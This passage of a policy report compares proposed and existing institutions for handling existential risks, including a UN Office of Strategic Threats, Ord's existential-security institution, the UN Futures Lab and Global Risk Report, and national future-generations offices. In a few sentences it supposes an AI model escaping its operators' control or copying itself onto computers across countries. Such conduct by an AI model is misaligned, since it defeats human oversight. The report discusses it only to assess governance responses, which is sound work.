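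The nearest comparable detailed design is a plan for the British government in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021). Eight new units inside government departments would manage extreme risks day to day, in areas including AI safety, biological security and the electricity grid. A chief risk officer, with a supporting office, would be accountable for the whole effort. An independent institute would audit the work and advise the officer. The plan would cost £4.12 million a year, plus £4.14 million for the first changes.

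A unit in a human-security body would resemble the chief risk officer's team without the rest of the structure. No department would have to act on its advice, and nobody outside it would check its judgements. Even the British plan would cost about $5.7 million a year at 2021 exchange rates, not much less than the roughly $7 million the Trust Fund for Human Security probably received in 2018 or 2019.

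A cheaper version might have four specialists who collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, study which essential services would fail if an AI system disrupted computer networks, and advise UNDP's country offices on backups. They could report to the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, as the Human Security Unit does. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the team would need $1 million, which is the most the Trust Fund usually pays towards a single operational programme.

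### Benefits and costs of sharing a home

A unit inside a human-security body would start with useful knowledge and contacts. UNDP (1994) set out to find early warning signs that a society was approaching a crisis. UNDP's country offices are well placed to learn which hospitals, payment systems and water companies people cannot do without. AI specialists in a laboratory would struggle to learn this alone, and a unit that combined the two kinds of expertise could improve the work of both.

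The unit would also benefit from the acceptance human security has won, but the countries most receptive to the idea are not the ones best placed to control AI. Gasper found that it appealed mostly to small and medium-sized powers, and that big powers were slower to adopt it. Japan and Switzerland both include it in their foreign policy, according to *The Paradox of Human Security*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Morrissey notes criticism that governments have applied it more in the global South than in the North. The companies with the most capable AI systems, however, are mostly in the United States and China.

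The acceptance is not secure either. Gasper reports that the G77, a group of developing countries, suspected that human security gave stronger powers an excuse to intervene. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained in 2006 that the UN's broader ambitions would restrain US power. A unit that worked on AI could provoke both complaints if poorer countries thought it would lead to outside inspections and Washington thought it would hold back American companies.

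Governments that support human security may also avoid the parts that conflict with their own interests. After the campaign against landmines succeeded in the 1990s, a group of states called the Human Security Network turned to small arms. Gasper writes that they dealt only with the illegal trade because several leading members were major exporters. Governments might likewise welcome a unit's work on criminals who use AI but object when it examined companies in their own countries. The work on small arms still had some value, since critics could use the members' own language to hold them to account.

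The Trust Fund would be a poor source of emergency money because it allocates funds through yearly calls and requires national consent. These limits would matter less to a unit that produced analysis and warnings than to one that ran programmes, provided that the analysis unit's salaries did not depend on the yearly calls.

In a small institution, the money would still probably come from people with urgent needs. At $1 million a year, the unit could take the place of one Trust Fund programme in a poor country. A health programme that saved a life for every $5,000 would save 200 people with the same money. To match that in expected lives, the unit would have to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people by one in 25 million. This seems achievable for a team that got one important warning to the right person, but nobody could ever confirm that the risk had fallen,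 whereas officials can check whether a clinic opened.

That difference would count against the unit whenever the budget shrank. Gasper quotes the researcher Sverre Lodgaard, who contrasted a "textbook logic" of prevention with a "political logic" of waiting for the crisis. Lodgaard doubted that anyone could reconcile them unless the UN had its own source of finance. The Human Security Unit relies on Japan and is far from financially independent. A famine or an impatient donor might be enough to make the host institution move the four specialists to other work.

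Donors could reduce this danger by guaranteeing the unit's budget for several years and letting it publish its findings without the host's approval. But a unit with those protections would be close to a separate office, such as the UN Office on Strategic Threats that the Millennium Project, a think tank, has proposed.

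## What would a separate UN office for existential threats do?

The UN Office of Strategic Threats proposed by the Millennium Project would study dangers to humanity's survival and coordinate research on them. It would have its own mandate but no power over governments or companies. Toby Ord has described a far stronger institution that would require countries to give up some sovereignty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made several more modest proposals in 2021. Governments have been more willing to accept studies and reports than new powers.

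### The Millennium Project's proposal

The idea for a separate UN office came up on 1 March 2021 during World Future Day, an online conference of about a thousand experts from 65 countries. Its host, the Millennium Project, is a worldwide network of people who study possible futures for a living. In April, the network published a short memo, *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021), arguing that UN agencies handle many separate problems but "no single point in the UN system" deals with long-term threats to human survival.

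In June, 200 signatories made the same case to Guterres in an open letter, *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021). They included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Oscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's chief executive, argued in its press release that "the immediate crises always seem to overrule the long-term concerns". He therefore wanted an office that worked only on what could make humanity extinct and how to prevent it.

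The office would have four tasks:

- Identify long-range threats to humanity's survival.
- Monitor how those threats change.
- Anticipate how they might develop, including how several might reinforce one another.
- Coordinate research on them among governments, UN agencies, universities and companies.

The memo's proposal is slightly more ambitious than the letter's because the office would also coordinate efforts to prevent the threats. Coordinating research on AI control requires only that researchers cooperate, and they often want to know what others are doing. Coordinating prevention would require AI companies and their governments to change their plans. The Millennium Project did not explain how the office would persuade them and gave no budget or staff size.

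As a first step, the signatories wanted the General Assembly to pass a resolution in September 2021 telling the UN Secretariat to study whether the office was feasible. A government would have had to propose the resolution, and none appears to have done so. That same month Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, which contained several proposals of its own on long-term risk, and the Millennium Project turned its attention to those.

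### Ten threats and one test

The press release lists ten threats. The five familiar ones are loss of control over future forms of AI, nuclear escalation, severe pandemics, an asteroid collision, and a single person with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely biological. The others are poisonous gas from oceans that global warming has deprived of oxygen, malicious nanotechnology, a particle accelerator accident, the weakening of the Earth's magnetic field, and bursts of gamma rays from the sun.

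The Millennium Project would limit the office to threats that could cause human extinction. It therefore leaves out freshwater shortages, the concentration of wealth and ethnic violence, which it considers serious but survivable and which UN agencies already work on. This limit would keep the office from gradually becoming another development agency, which might happen to a unit inside a human-security body.

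However, the test measures how bad a threat could be, not how likely it is. A particle accelerator accident passes, although cosmic rays more energetic than anything an accelerator can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. The magnetic field has also weakened and reversed many times, and early humans lived through the last full reversal, about 780,000 years ago. If the office gave every threat on the list equal attention, it would waste most of its time.

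A small budget would leave a separate office with few specialists for each threat. The UN Futures Lab, the closest existing body, asked for $1.88 million for 2025. At $250,000 per specialist, that would pay for seven people. If the office divided them equally among ten threats, AI would get less than one full-time specialist.

It is reasonable for the office to examine a threat before dismissing it. Two physicists might settle the accelerator question in a month, and the office could then return to AI. But the proposal has no rule for ranking threats or dropping them, so a government that disliked the office's work on AI could ask it to spend more time on other threats, such as gamma rays.

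The test also separates extinction from some of its possible causes. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and depend on the Indus river system, so a water shortage could contribute to a nuclear crisis. Liu and colleagues would treat the shortage as a vulnerability, and an office that ignored it would understand the nuclear threat less well. The office could study such causes as part of its work on how threats reinforce one another, provided that its staff may study subjects that belong to other agencies.

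### Would the office duplicate existing agencies?

International bodies already work on most of the likelier threats on the list.

| Threat | Main international bodies | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | The UN's scientific panel on AI | Inspect companies or order them to stop |
| Nuclear war | International Atomic Energy Agency and UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | Control the arsenals of nuclear-armed states |
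| Natural pandemics | World Health Organization | Force a country to admit investigators |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention and its small support unit | Carry out routine inspections |
| Asteroid collision | UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, with national space agencies | Deflect an asteroid without those agencies |

These bodies mostly lack power, and an office that could only study and coordinate would lack it too. The objection about duplication is also stronger than in 2021, because the General Assembly has since created the AI panel. A second UN group that reviewed the same research on AI control would add little.

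The proposers wanted the office to serve the agencies by bringing their information together, not to replace them. No single body in the table fully covers some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic that AI had made easier to start. The AI panel knows about AI models, the World Health Organization knows about outbreaks, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers the deliberate use of pathogens. The best reason to have a small office seems to be that it could bring together information from all three.

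Day gives some support to the claim of a gap, citing a 2023 study for the UN's disaster-risk office that found the UN system poorly prepared for global catastrophic risk. But Day also complains that the UN already "generates endless acts of coordination", and that each reform adds another layer of bureaucracy. An office could easily become one more layer if agencies had to attend its meetings and fill in its questionnaires. To avoid this, it would need to focus on a few specific questions that no agency could answer alone.

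Day also worries that the few experts in a central body make worse decisions than a larger and more varied group would, and cites research in which diverse groups of amateurs solved problems better than small groups of experts. This objection applies mainly to an institution that makes decisions for everyone. An office that only collected research could consult widely, though its founders' list of threats shows how much a small group's interests can influence an agenda.

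### Ord's institution for existential security

Ord wrote about a more powerful institution in a two-page essay for UNDP's *Human Development Report 2021/2022* (2022). He uses "existential security" to mean a lasting state of low risk, whereas Sears uses it to mean a policy. To reach that state, humanity would first have to reduce the dangers it already faces, such as nuclear war and climate change. It would then need the equivalent of fire brigades and fire-safety codes to keep new technologies from raising the risk again.

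Ord insists that the protection must last because humanity's chance of long-term survival can fall but never recover. Day cites Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the same risk recurred every century:

| What happens to the risk | Chance of surviving ten centuries |
|---|---|
| It stays at one in six per century | (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent |
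| An institution halves it for one century and then closes | (11/12) × (5/6)⁹, or about 18 percent |
| An institution halves it for all ten centuries | (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42 percent |

An institution that lasts a century, longer than the UN has existed, barely changes humanity's chance of long-term survival. Even permanently halving the risk would not be enough for the timescale Ord has in mind. Humanity has survived about 3,000 centuries, and to have an even chance of surviving another 3,000, the risk would have to fall to about one in 4,300 per century. A temporary institution could still be valuable if it got humanity through an unusually dangerous period, such as the development of advanced AI, and the risk then fell for other reasons.

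Ord thinks the institution would need foresight, which he would get from forecasters who can put accurate probabilities on future events. Such forecasters could also give the Office of Strategic Threats the ranking it lacks. He thinks the institution would also need the trust of the public and of political leaders in many countries, and suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports the state of scientific agreement with input from all nations. Finally, it would need to be very good at coordinating countries and have their firm and lasting support.

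The obstacles are mostly political. Ord expects countries to disagree over the uneven burdens of prevention and to be reluctant to give up sovereignty. In 2022 he acknowledged that they did not yet support the idea enough to begin, but thought this might change over years or decades. A new crisis could speed this up, as the Second World War did for the UN, and move the idea "from unthinkable to inevitable".

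That is a weak basis for planning on AI. The crisis would have to frighten governments into giving up sovereignty but still leave them able to act. The 2026 incident at OpenAI left everyone able to act but has not produced such an institution. If governments needed decades to accept this loss of sovereignty, they would also be acting long after the dates Hassabis and Legg forecast.

Ord compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity, with rules that restrain later generations but that they can amend when circumstances change. He describes what a successful institution would be like, but does not say who would vote, what inspectors could see or what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

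The ability to amend the rules is also Ord's best answer to Hobson and Corry, who fear that a security elite would claim to speak for humanity. It is only a partial answer, because an institution strong enough to restrain the United States and China might also be able to resist reform.

*To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a reply from the Alternative Global, a website on community politics, objects that trust has to grow upwards from communities. It questions whether national elites, or even the IPCC, can create enough legitimacy from above. People probably would resist an institution they had no part in. But trust within communities would not get inspectors into a data centre, and someone would still have to negotiate an agreement between governments.

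### An office that advises and an institution that can bind

Suppose an American company plans to train an AI model, and outside researchers think the model might escape its operators' control. The Office of Strategic Threats could collect the published test results, ask the company for any unpublished ones, brief the Secretary-General and publish a warning. But the company could refuse, and the US government could let the training go ahead.

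An institution with binding powers could require the US government to delay the training until inspectors had seen the results. The UN has two main ways to create such an obligation. Governments can ratify a treaty, which binds only those that join, or the Security Council can order a state to act, though the United States and China can each veto such an order. Either way, the institution could not constrain an American company unless the US government had agreed to its powers.

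A treaty negotiated in advance still has an advantage over asking for consent during a crisis. Before a crisis, no government knows whose company will cause the first serious problem, so each has some reason to accept limits that will also protect it from the others. Once the problem is an American model, for example, the American government has much more to lose by agreeing to limits.

Glenn accepts that research alone would not make AI safe, and in Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023) calls for "a global agreement enforced globally", which Glenn argues only the UN can provide. This reasonably answers the objection that the proposed office would lack authority, since the office could do the preparatory work and governments could supply the authority later.

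Climate policy offers some support for that sequence. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. But scientific advice can help bring about a treaty quickly without making it effective. Day points out that after four decades of research on human-caused warming, governments at the COP28 climate conference in 2023 still could not agree to phase out fossil fuels.

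Glenn's timetable is out of date. Glenn reasoned that if AGI was ten to twenty years away, and an international agreement would take as long to prepare, governments should begin at once. If Hassabis's forecast is right, it would probably take too long to carry out a feasibility study, then set up a new office, then do the research, and then negotiate a treaty. Glenn, who has since chaired an expert panel on AGI, now has a stronger case for working on the treaty directly.

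### What became of the Secretary-General's proposals

Ord was one of the people who advised on *Our Common Agenda*, and he said he had never imagined so many proposals of this kind in one UN report. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Guterres suggested four instruments that overlap with the proposed office, as well as a Special Envoy for Future Generations.

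| Proposal | Plan in 2021 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Futures Lab | Assess how policies affect the future, and report on major trends and catastrophic risks | Founded in 2023; mainly trains and advises UN staff and their partners |
| Global risk report | A report to governments every five years | First report published in 2025; second promised by December 2026 |
| Emergency Platform | Convene governments, UN bodies and others in a major crisis | Not named in the 2024 agreement; the UN has worked on general procedures instead |
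| Trusteeship Council | Turn a dormant UN body into a forum for future generations | No new role |

Guterres's office asked the Millennium Project what futurists thought of the foresight proposals. In 2022, 189 people from 54 countries took part in a Delphi survey, in which participants read one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. More than half rated the Futures Lab the most critical of the five proposals. They wanted it to combine data from every UN agency and become the "foresight brain of humanity". Futurists are likely to favour more work on the future, so their preference for the lab is weak evidence that governments needed it.

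The real Lab is much smaller. Its 2025 plan, *UN Futures Lab Network Joint Programme* (2024), describes a team in New York, Geneva, Helsinki and Nairobi that helps UN staff use strategic foresight in their planning. The team produced the UN's first foresight guide and runs a network of about 2,250 people. It relies on Spain for new money, and the Secretary-General's office was to receive none of the $1.88 million. The plan's example subjects include migration, food security, water and climate change, but not AI or human extinction.

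The Lab has therefore dropped most of what would have made it resemble an office for existential threats. It usefully helps other agencies think ahead about their existing work, but they are unlikely to ask for a study of how humanity might die out. The Lab also rarely runs a project without a partner, so it would struggle to start such a study alone.

The Lab's future is also uncertain because the 2025 plan covered only twelve months. In April 2026, the UN chose strategic foresight as one of three subjects for pilot "Joint Knowledge Hubs", according to *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026). The hubs are meant to pool expertise across agencies and remove duplication. A foresight hub could make the Lab's work more permanent, or it could absorb the Lab. Either way, an administration trying to merge overlapping teams will be reluctant to open another office.

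### A platform without a name

The Emergency Platform, which Guterres detailed in *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), would have dealt with a crisis already under way. The United Nations described it as "a set of protocols" to activate when needed, with no permanent staff or building. China Daily reported that Guterres answered the charge of duplication by promising that the Platform would not displace the Security Council or other intergovernmental bodies.

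Day called the Platform quite feasible but noted that governments found it contentious. Shortly before the 2024 Summit of the Future, the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) listed questions that an agreement would leave unresolved, including who could trigger a platform and who would pay for it.

At the summit, governments adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*. In Action 54, they asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to complex global shocks, within existing authorities and in consultation with governments. The action does not mention the Emergency Platform, and it requires respect for national ownership and consent, the same principles that restrict the human-security bodies.

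The Pact defines a complex global shock as an event with severely disruptive consequences for a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. This would cover a pandemic like Covid-19, but not an AI model that had copied itself onto computers in several countries and had not yet harmed anyone, even though intervention would be most useful at that stage.

UN officials have continued the work under these limits. They set up an internal task team and prepared a short paper by mid-2025, according to *Action 54(a)*, a UN page that tracks progress on the Pact. They planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year, and Guterres promised standard operating procedures by December 2025. It is unclear whether those procedures are now in force. Even if they are, they can only organise powers the UN already has.

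The proposal to repurpose the Trusteeship Council made even less progress. The Council supervised territories on their way to independence and has been inactive since the last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994. Guterres invited governments to use it as a forum to advise on global risks on behalf of future generations. The Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith organisation, called for amending the UN Charter to give the Council this responsibility. Two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify an amendment.

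Day doubted that governments unable to agree on the Emergency Platform would agree to repurpose the Trusteeship Council, and the idea appears to have gone no further. Repurposing the Council would have been an odd use of political effort, since it could only have given advice, and the General Assembly can arrange for advice without amending the Charter.

### What the Global Risk Report found about AI

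The proposal for a global risk report survived best. The International Environment Forum (2025) announced the first report on 3 July 2025, although its survey ran from February to May 2024. The United Nations (2024) began with more than 100 risks from 40 earlier reports and reduced them to 28. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, after removing those from people who did not consent or left too much blank. The 1,111 included 83 government representatives, 436 risk experts and academics, and 387 people from civil society organisations. Almost half of all respondents came from Europe and North America.

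Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, and "AI and frontier technologies" came 17th with 31.0. Scores in the middle of the ranking were close, though, and another 1.7 points would have put AI in the top ten.

AI came first on a different question, about when each risk would do significant harm. For AI, 42 percent chose the next one to seven years, more than for any other risk. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* took its headline from this result. Respondents could expect AI to do harm soon and still consider sixteen other risks more important.

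They also rated how well international institutions could handle each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very able):

| Risk | Identify it early | Make it less likely | Limit the harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| All 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
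| Space-based event, such as an asteroid or solar flare | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Each person answered these questions for only five risks, so about 200 people rated AI. With so few, a gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance, but the half-point gap in identifying AI risks early is probably real. That gap gives some support to the Millennium Project, because the office it proposes would identify threats. However, governments have since created the AI panel for much the same purpose.

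The survey cannot show how worried people were about losing control of AI, because the UN defined the AI risk as harmful effects of progress in the technology and gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. It asked about harm to "a large portion of humanity", which is a much lower bar than extinction, and told respondents that they needed no specialist knowledge. The answers record opinion in early 2024, before most of the progress that METR has measured.

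Space-based events ranked last in the survey for both importance and preparedness. An office would therefore ignore asteroids if it followed public opinion, but start with them if it looked only for neglected threats. Both approaches need an estimate of how likely each threat is, so Ord's forecasters would be a better guide than a survey.

Guterres responded to the results by promising to set up one new team immediately, to deal with misinformation and disinformation. This was reasonable, since respondents ranked the problem third in importance and 84 percent thought it was already doing significant harm. Glenn would also have predicted this choice, because the UN's first new team was for a danger that was already visible.

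The UN also asked what prevented a better response to the risks. Respondents blamed poor data in about 8 percent of their answers, and weak coordination or a lack of political consensus in about 30 percent. An Office of Strategic Threats could improve the data and perhaps some of the coordination, but consensus would have to come from governments, which declined to name the Emergency Platform in the Pact in 2024.

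## Do offices created for the long term survive and change decisions?

Governments have set up several offices to represent the long term, and most of the best-known ones have closed or lost their independence. The UN's Special Envoy for Future Generations was never established. It is the closest precedent for the unit and the office proposed for existential risk, because it would have cost about $1 million a year and member states had already welcomed its purpose.

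### An envoy the UN never appointed

Malta proposed a "guardian" for future generations at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, but governments left it out of the final agreement. Campaigners tried again at the Rio+20 summit in 2012 and failed, according to the United Nations University's *How a “guardian” for future generations can transform global policymaking* (2025). Guterres revived the idea in *Our Common Agenda*. In the Declaration on Future Generations of September 2024, governments "took note" of the proposal but did not commit to acting on it.

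Two weeks later Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced that Guterres would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". UN officials finished the job description and a budget by the end of July 2025. By then, the committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets had refused to support the post.

| Date | UN regular budget | Envoy's office |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Guterres proposes $3,714.9 million for 2026 | $1,062,800 and five posts |
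| June 2025 | Budget committee reviews the envoy's post | Committee refuses it |
| September 2025 | Guterres cuts the proposal to $3,238.2 million, before price adjustments | Nothing |
| December 2025 | General Assembly approves $3,450.4 million for 2026 | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Guterres proposes a further cut of $40.8 million for 2027 | Still on hold |

The United Nations progress tracker attributes the delay to reform and to the organisation's finances. Guterres launched a cost-cutting programme called UN80 in March 2025, and the 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts. IISD reported that member states owed the UN almost $1.6 billion in December 2025. In July 2026 the UN's controller warned that cash for the regular budget would run out after August (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). The United States, which owes the most, has pressed for further cuts of more than $1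 billion (IANS, *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*, 2026).

But a shortage of money does not fully explain the refusal. The envoy's office would have taken about one dollar in every 3,500 of the budget Guterres first proposed. It would have taken nothing from the 2025 budget, because donors were to pay for the post. The budget committee refused it on those terms too, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). Campaigners at the School of International Futures still say in *Why an UN envoy for future generations cannot wait* that philanthropists would fund it.

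The committee may have had good reason to be wary of donor funding. In the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), Guterres asked to move three donor-funded posts in the envoy's office onto the regular budget and add two more. Member states would therefore have had to pay every year, starting in 2026, for posts that donors had funded in 2025. Some governments also doubted the idea itself. During the negotiations, several struggled to see how future generations differed from young people, and others asked whether anyone could represent people who do not exist.

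The envoy's prospects have not improved since. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, found the appointment still on hold almost two years after the summit. Guterres, the envoy's main sponsor, leaves office on 31 December 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*), and by mid-November member states had not chosen a successor (Kossaify, 2026, *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general*). The next secretary-general will inherit a plan to downgrade 14 senior positions (Global Issues, 2026, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*) and, to appoint an envoy, would have to explain why the UN needed a new senior position.

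The United Nations University expected the envoy, if appointed, to serve for only about three years, mostly raising awareness. Day wanted the UN to reverse the refusal but conceded in *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (United Nations University, 2025) that an envoy could neither compel governments to be more ambitious nor directly influence the budget.

### A cheaper network and a deadline in 2028

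The UN is instead building a network of "focal points", existing staff in each agency who take on future generations as an extra duty. It planned a first meeting for early 2026 and set a deadline of 30 June for establishing the network, which its tracker lists as in progress. Jamaica and the Netherlands have also gathered a group of supportive governments. Tilbury thinks this less visible work may be as important as an envoy.

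A network of focal points costs little, and a budget committee would find nothing obvious to cut. But every member has another job, so the crises that occupy their agency will take up their time too, and nobody senior would notice if the network's work stopped.

The General Assembly will, however, review progress on the Declaration at a high-level meeting at the start of its 2028 session, and the Secretary-General must prepare a report for the meeting. Having to report publicly gives officials some reason to make progress.

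The European Union moved faster on the same agenda. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, with a named commissioner, Glenn Micallef, and a progress report due in early 2028. The Commission already had a commissioner, staff and a budget it could use, so it did not have to ask anyone for a new post. Both processes concern the future in general, not human extinction or AI. They show how readily governments will assign staff to such a broad concern, which is easier to support than limits on a particular technology.

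### Six national offices

National governments have run experiments of this kind for longer. The table compares six of them.

| Office | Legal basis | Powers | Size or budget | Lifespan | A decision it influenced | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Act of parliament, 2001 | Demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | Small staff inside parliament | 2001–2006 | Mostly delays and amendments; no famous reversal | Parliament named no successor, then abolished it in 2010 |
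| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Act of parliament, 2007 | Investigate complaints, obtain documents, intervene in court cases | About 35 staff | 2008–2011 as an independent office | Opposed a power station near the Tokaj vineyards, which the developer never built | Merged into a general ombudsman's office, with a deputy for the subject |
| Welsh Future Generations Commissioner | Act of the Welsh parliament, 2015 | Advise, review and make recommendations that public bodies must answer | Roughly £1.5–2 million a year | Since 2016 | Argued against a motorway that the government cancelled in 2019 | Active |
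| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliamentary committee, permanent since 2000 | Study issues and reply to the government's report on the future | 17 members of parliament and a small secretariat | Since 1993 | None that anyone can easily isolate | Active |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress, 1972 | Research and advice for Congress | About $22 million a year at the end | 1974–1995 | A 1983 study preceded legal limits on lie-detector tests | Congress stopped its funding |
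| US National Security Council directorate for global health security | Presidential decision, 2016 | Coordinate government departments | Part of the council's staff | 2016–2018, and again from 2021 | Wrote a pandemic playbook, which officials largely set aside in 2020 | Merged, revived, then partly replaced by an office that Congress created |

Parliaments and presidents closed or merged four of the six offices, for varying reasons. Three cases show the different ways such an office can fail or succeed.

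### How Congress closed its technology office

The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest long-running precedent in any legislature for a unit that studies AI. Congress created it because members had to vote on complicated technologies and relied on the president's officials for information. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided which studies to begin.

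A study usually took a year or two. Staff recruited a panel that included experts and people with a stake in the outcome, reviewed the evidence, and set out several policy options without recommending any, so that the office could not easily be accused of taking sides. It produced some 750 reports over about two decades, on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing.

The lie-detector study is a good example of its influence. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more widely on government employees. The office reviewed the research and found little scientific support for using the tests to screen people not suspected of anything in particular. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from screening staff this way. Trade unions and civil-liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, so the study was only one cause. But it addressed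 a question legislators were already considering, which a study of possible human extinction rarely does.

The Office of Technology Assessment closed after Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections. They had promised a smaller government and started by cutting Congress's own staff. No scandal or famous mistake prompted the closure. Critics complained that the office's reports arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and that other bodies could do the work. Because the office had been carefully neutral, it also had no group of voters or industry that would miss it.

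Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office has existed legally for decades without any paid staff. It could reopen as soon as legislators funded it, which several have tried and failed to do. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, opened a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

### The Welsh commissioner and a cancelled motorway

Wales's future generations commissioner has less power than the title suggests, but the post is backed by legal duties on public bodies. The Well-being of Future Generations Act requires councils, health boards and the Welsh government to set long-term objectives and take account of them in their decisions. The commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations, which a public body must either follow or publish its reasons for doing something else.

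The best-known test was a plan to build a motorway south of Newport for about £1.6 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the plan did not meet the Act's goals and that the government had not properly considered alternatives. The inspector who ran the public inquiry recommended building the road. First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in June 2019, saying that Wales could not afford it and that it would do too much harm to protected wetlands.

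It is hard to say how much of this was Howe's doing. Drakeford had taken office six months earlier, the cost had risen, and environmental groups had fought the road for years. A different first minister could have read the same advice and approved the road. But the Act gave opponents an official who would make their case from inside the system, and it obliged ministers to argue about the long term in public.

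The Act has been less useful in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to hear a challenge to a school closure, partly because its duties were too general and aspirational to enforce. The commissioner's influence depends on ministers being embarrassed to ignore advice, and embarrassment might have little effect on an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Wales has kept the post of commissioner for a decade, and two people have held it. The fixed seven-year term is longer than a parliament, so no single government can easily outlast a commissioner. But the same party led the Welsh government throughout that decade, so the post had not yet been through a change of power like the one that ended the American office.

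### Offices with power to delay

Israel and Hungary gave their offices more power. Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could ask for reasonable time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in a busy legislature came close to a power to delay it. Members of parliament came to resent the interference and the expense, and when Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, they did not replace him.

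Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, could take up complaints from the public, demand documents and join lawsuits. His work was mostly environmental. His office stopped being independent in January 2012, when a new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one. A deputy still covers future generations, but has to persuade the chief ombudsman before the office acts.

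The Hungarian case is weak evidence that real power shortens an office's life, because the government had a two-thirds majority and was remaking many institutions at once, including ones that had nothing to do with the future. The Israeli case is stronger evidence, since legislators complained specifically about the commissioner's reach.

The American health-security directorate was also weak, and it did not survive either. President Obama's staff created it after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and President Trump's staff merged it into another team in 2018. When Covid-19 arrived less than two years later, former officials said that the merger had delayed the government's response. The officials who had carried out the merger replied that the same experts were still at work in the combined team. The merger's effect cannot be known, because the United States might have responded badly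 even with the directorate in place.

The directorate was not established by law, so closing it did not require a vote in Congress. Congress tried to fix this in 2022 by creating a White House pandemic office by statute. By mid-2025, under a new administration, that office reportedly had almost no staff.

### Britain's three lines of defence

The plan for the British government, the most carefully costed of these designs, was never set up in full. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) took its three layers from banks: departmental units, a chief risk officer and independent auditors.

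The plan was a response to Britain's failure to prepare for a pandemic like Covid-19. Before the pandemic, officials had estimated in the National Risk Register that an emerging infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths. They had prepared for influenza, the last pandemic they had worried about, and nobody outside the process had the job of challenging their assumptions.

| Part of the plan | Staff | Cost |
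|---|---|---|
| Eight risk units in government departments | 24 | £2.08 million |
| Chief risk officer and supporting office | 11 | £999,000 |
| Independent National Extreme Risks Institute | 13 | £1.02 million |
| Money for the first changes | – | £4.14 million |
| Ord's total | 48 | £8.26 million |

The rounded parts add up to about £20,000 less than the total. Ord describes the £4.14 million both as money for initial changes and as a yearly cost, so the cost after the first year is unclear. More than half of the £4.14 million, £2.19 million, was for AI. It would have paid for six experts to track AI progress and for a scheme to bring AI specialists into government. The AI unit would have had three people and cost £260,000.

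The chief risk officer would have had the power to make a named minister responsible for each risk and hold that minister to account. Ord wanted someone very senior, with support from the top of the civil service and an independent line to an oversight committee. *Three lines of defence*, the version sent to a House of Lords inquiry, replaced the chief risk officer with a deputy national security adviser, a title that fitted Whitehall better. Ord also reported that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about 20 qualified people were interested in the jobs.

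The Lords committee broadly agreed, and in December 2021 recommended a chief risk officer to lead a new resilience office. The government made more modest changes. In 2022 it split the Cabinet Office's emergencies team in two, one half to plan ahead and the other to deal with crises. In its Resilience Framework that December, it created a head of resilience and promised Parliament a yearly statement on risk. Officials also began to look further ahead in the national risk assessment and to consult more outside experts.

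Splitting the emergencies team directly addressed the crowding-out problem without a new institution. But the government left out the parts of Ord's plan that would have been awkward for ministers. It did not create a chief risk officer with authority over departments or an independent institute to audit them. In 2024, the public inquiry into Covid-19 called for an independent statutory body to advise on emergencies, which suggests that the gap remained.

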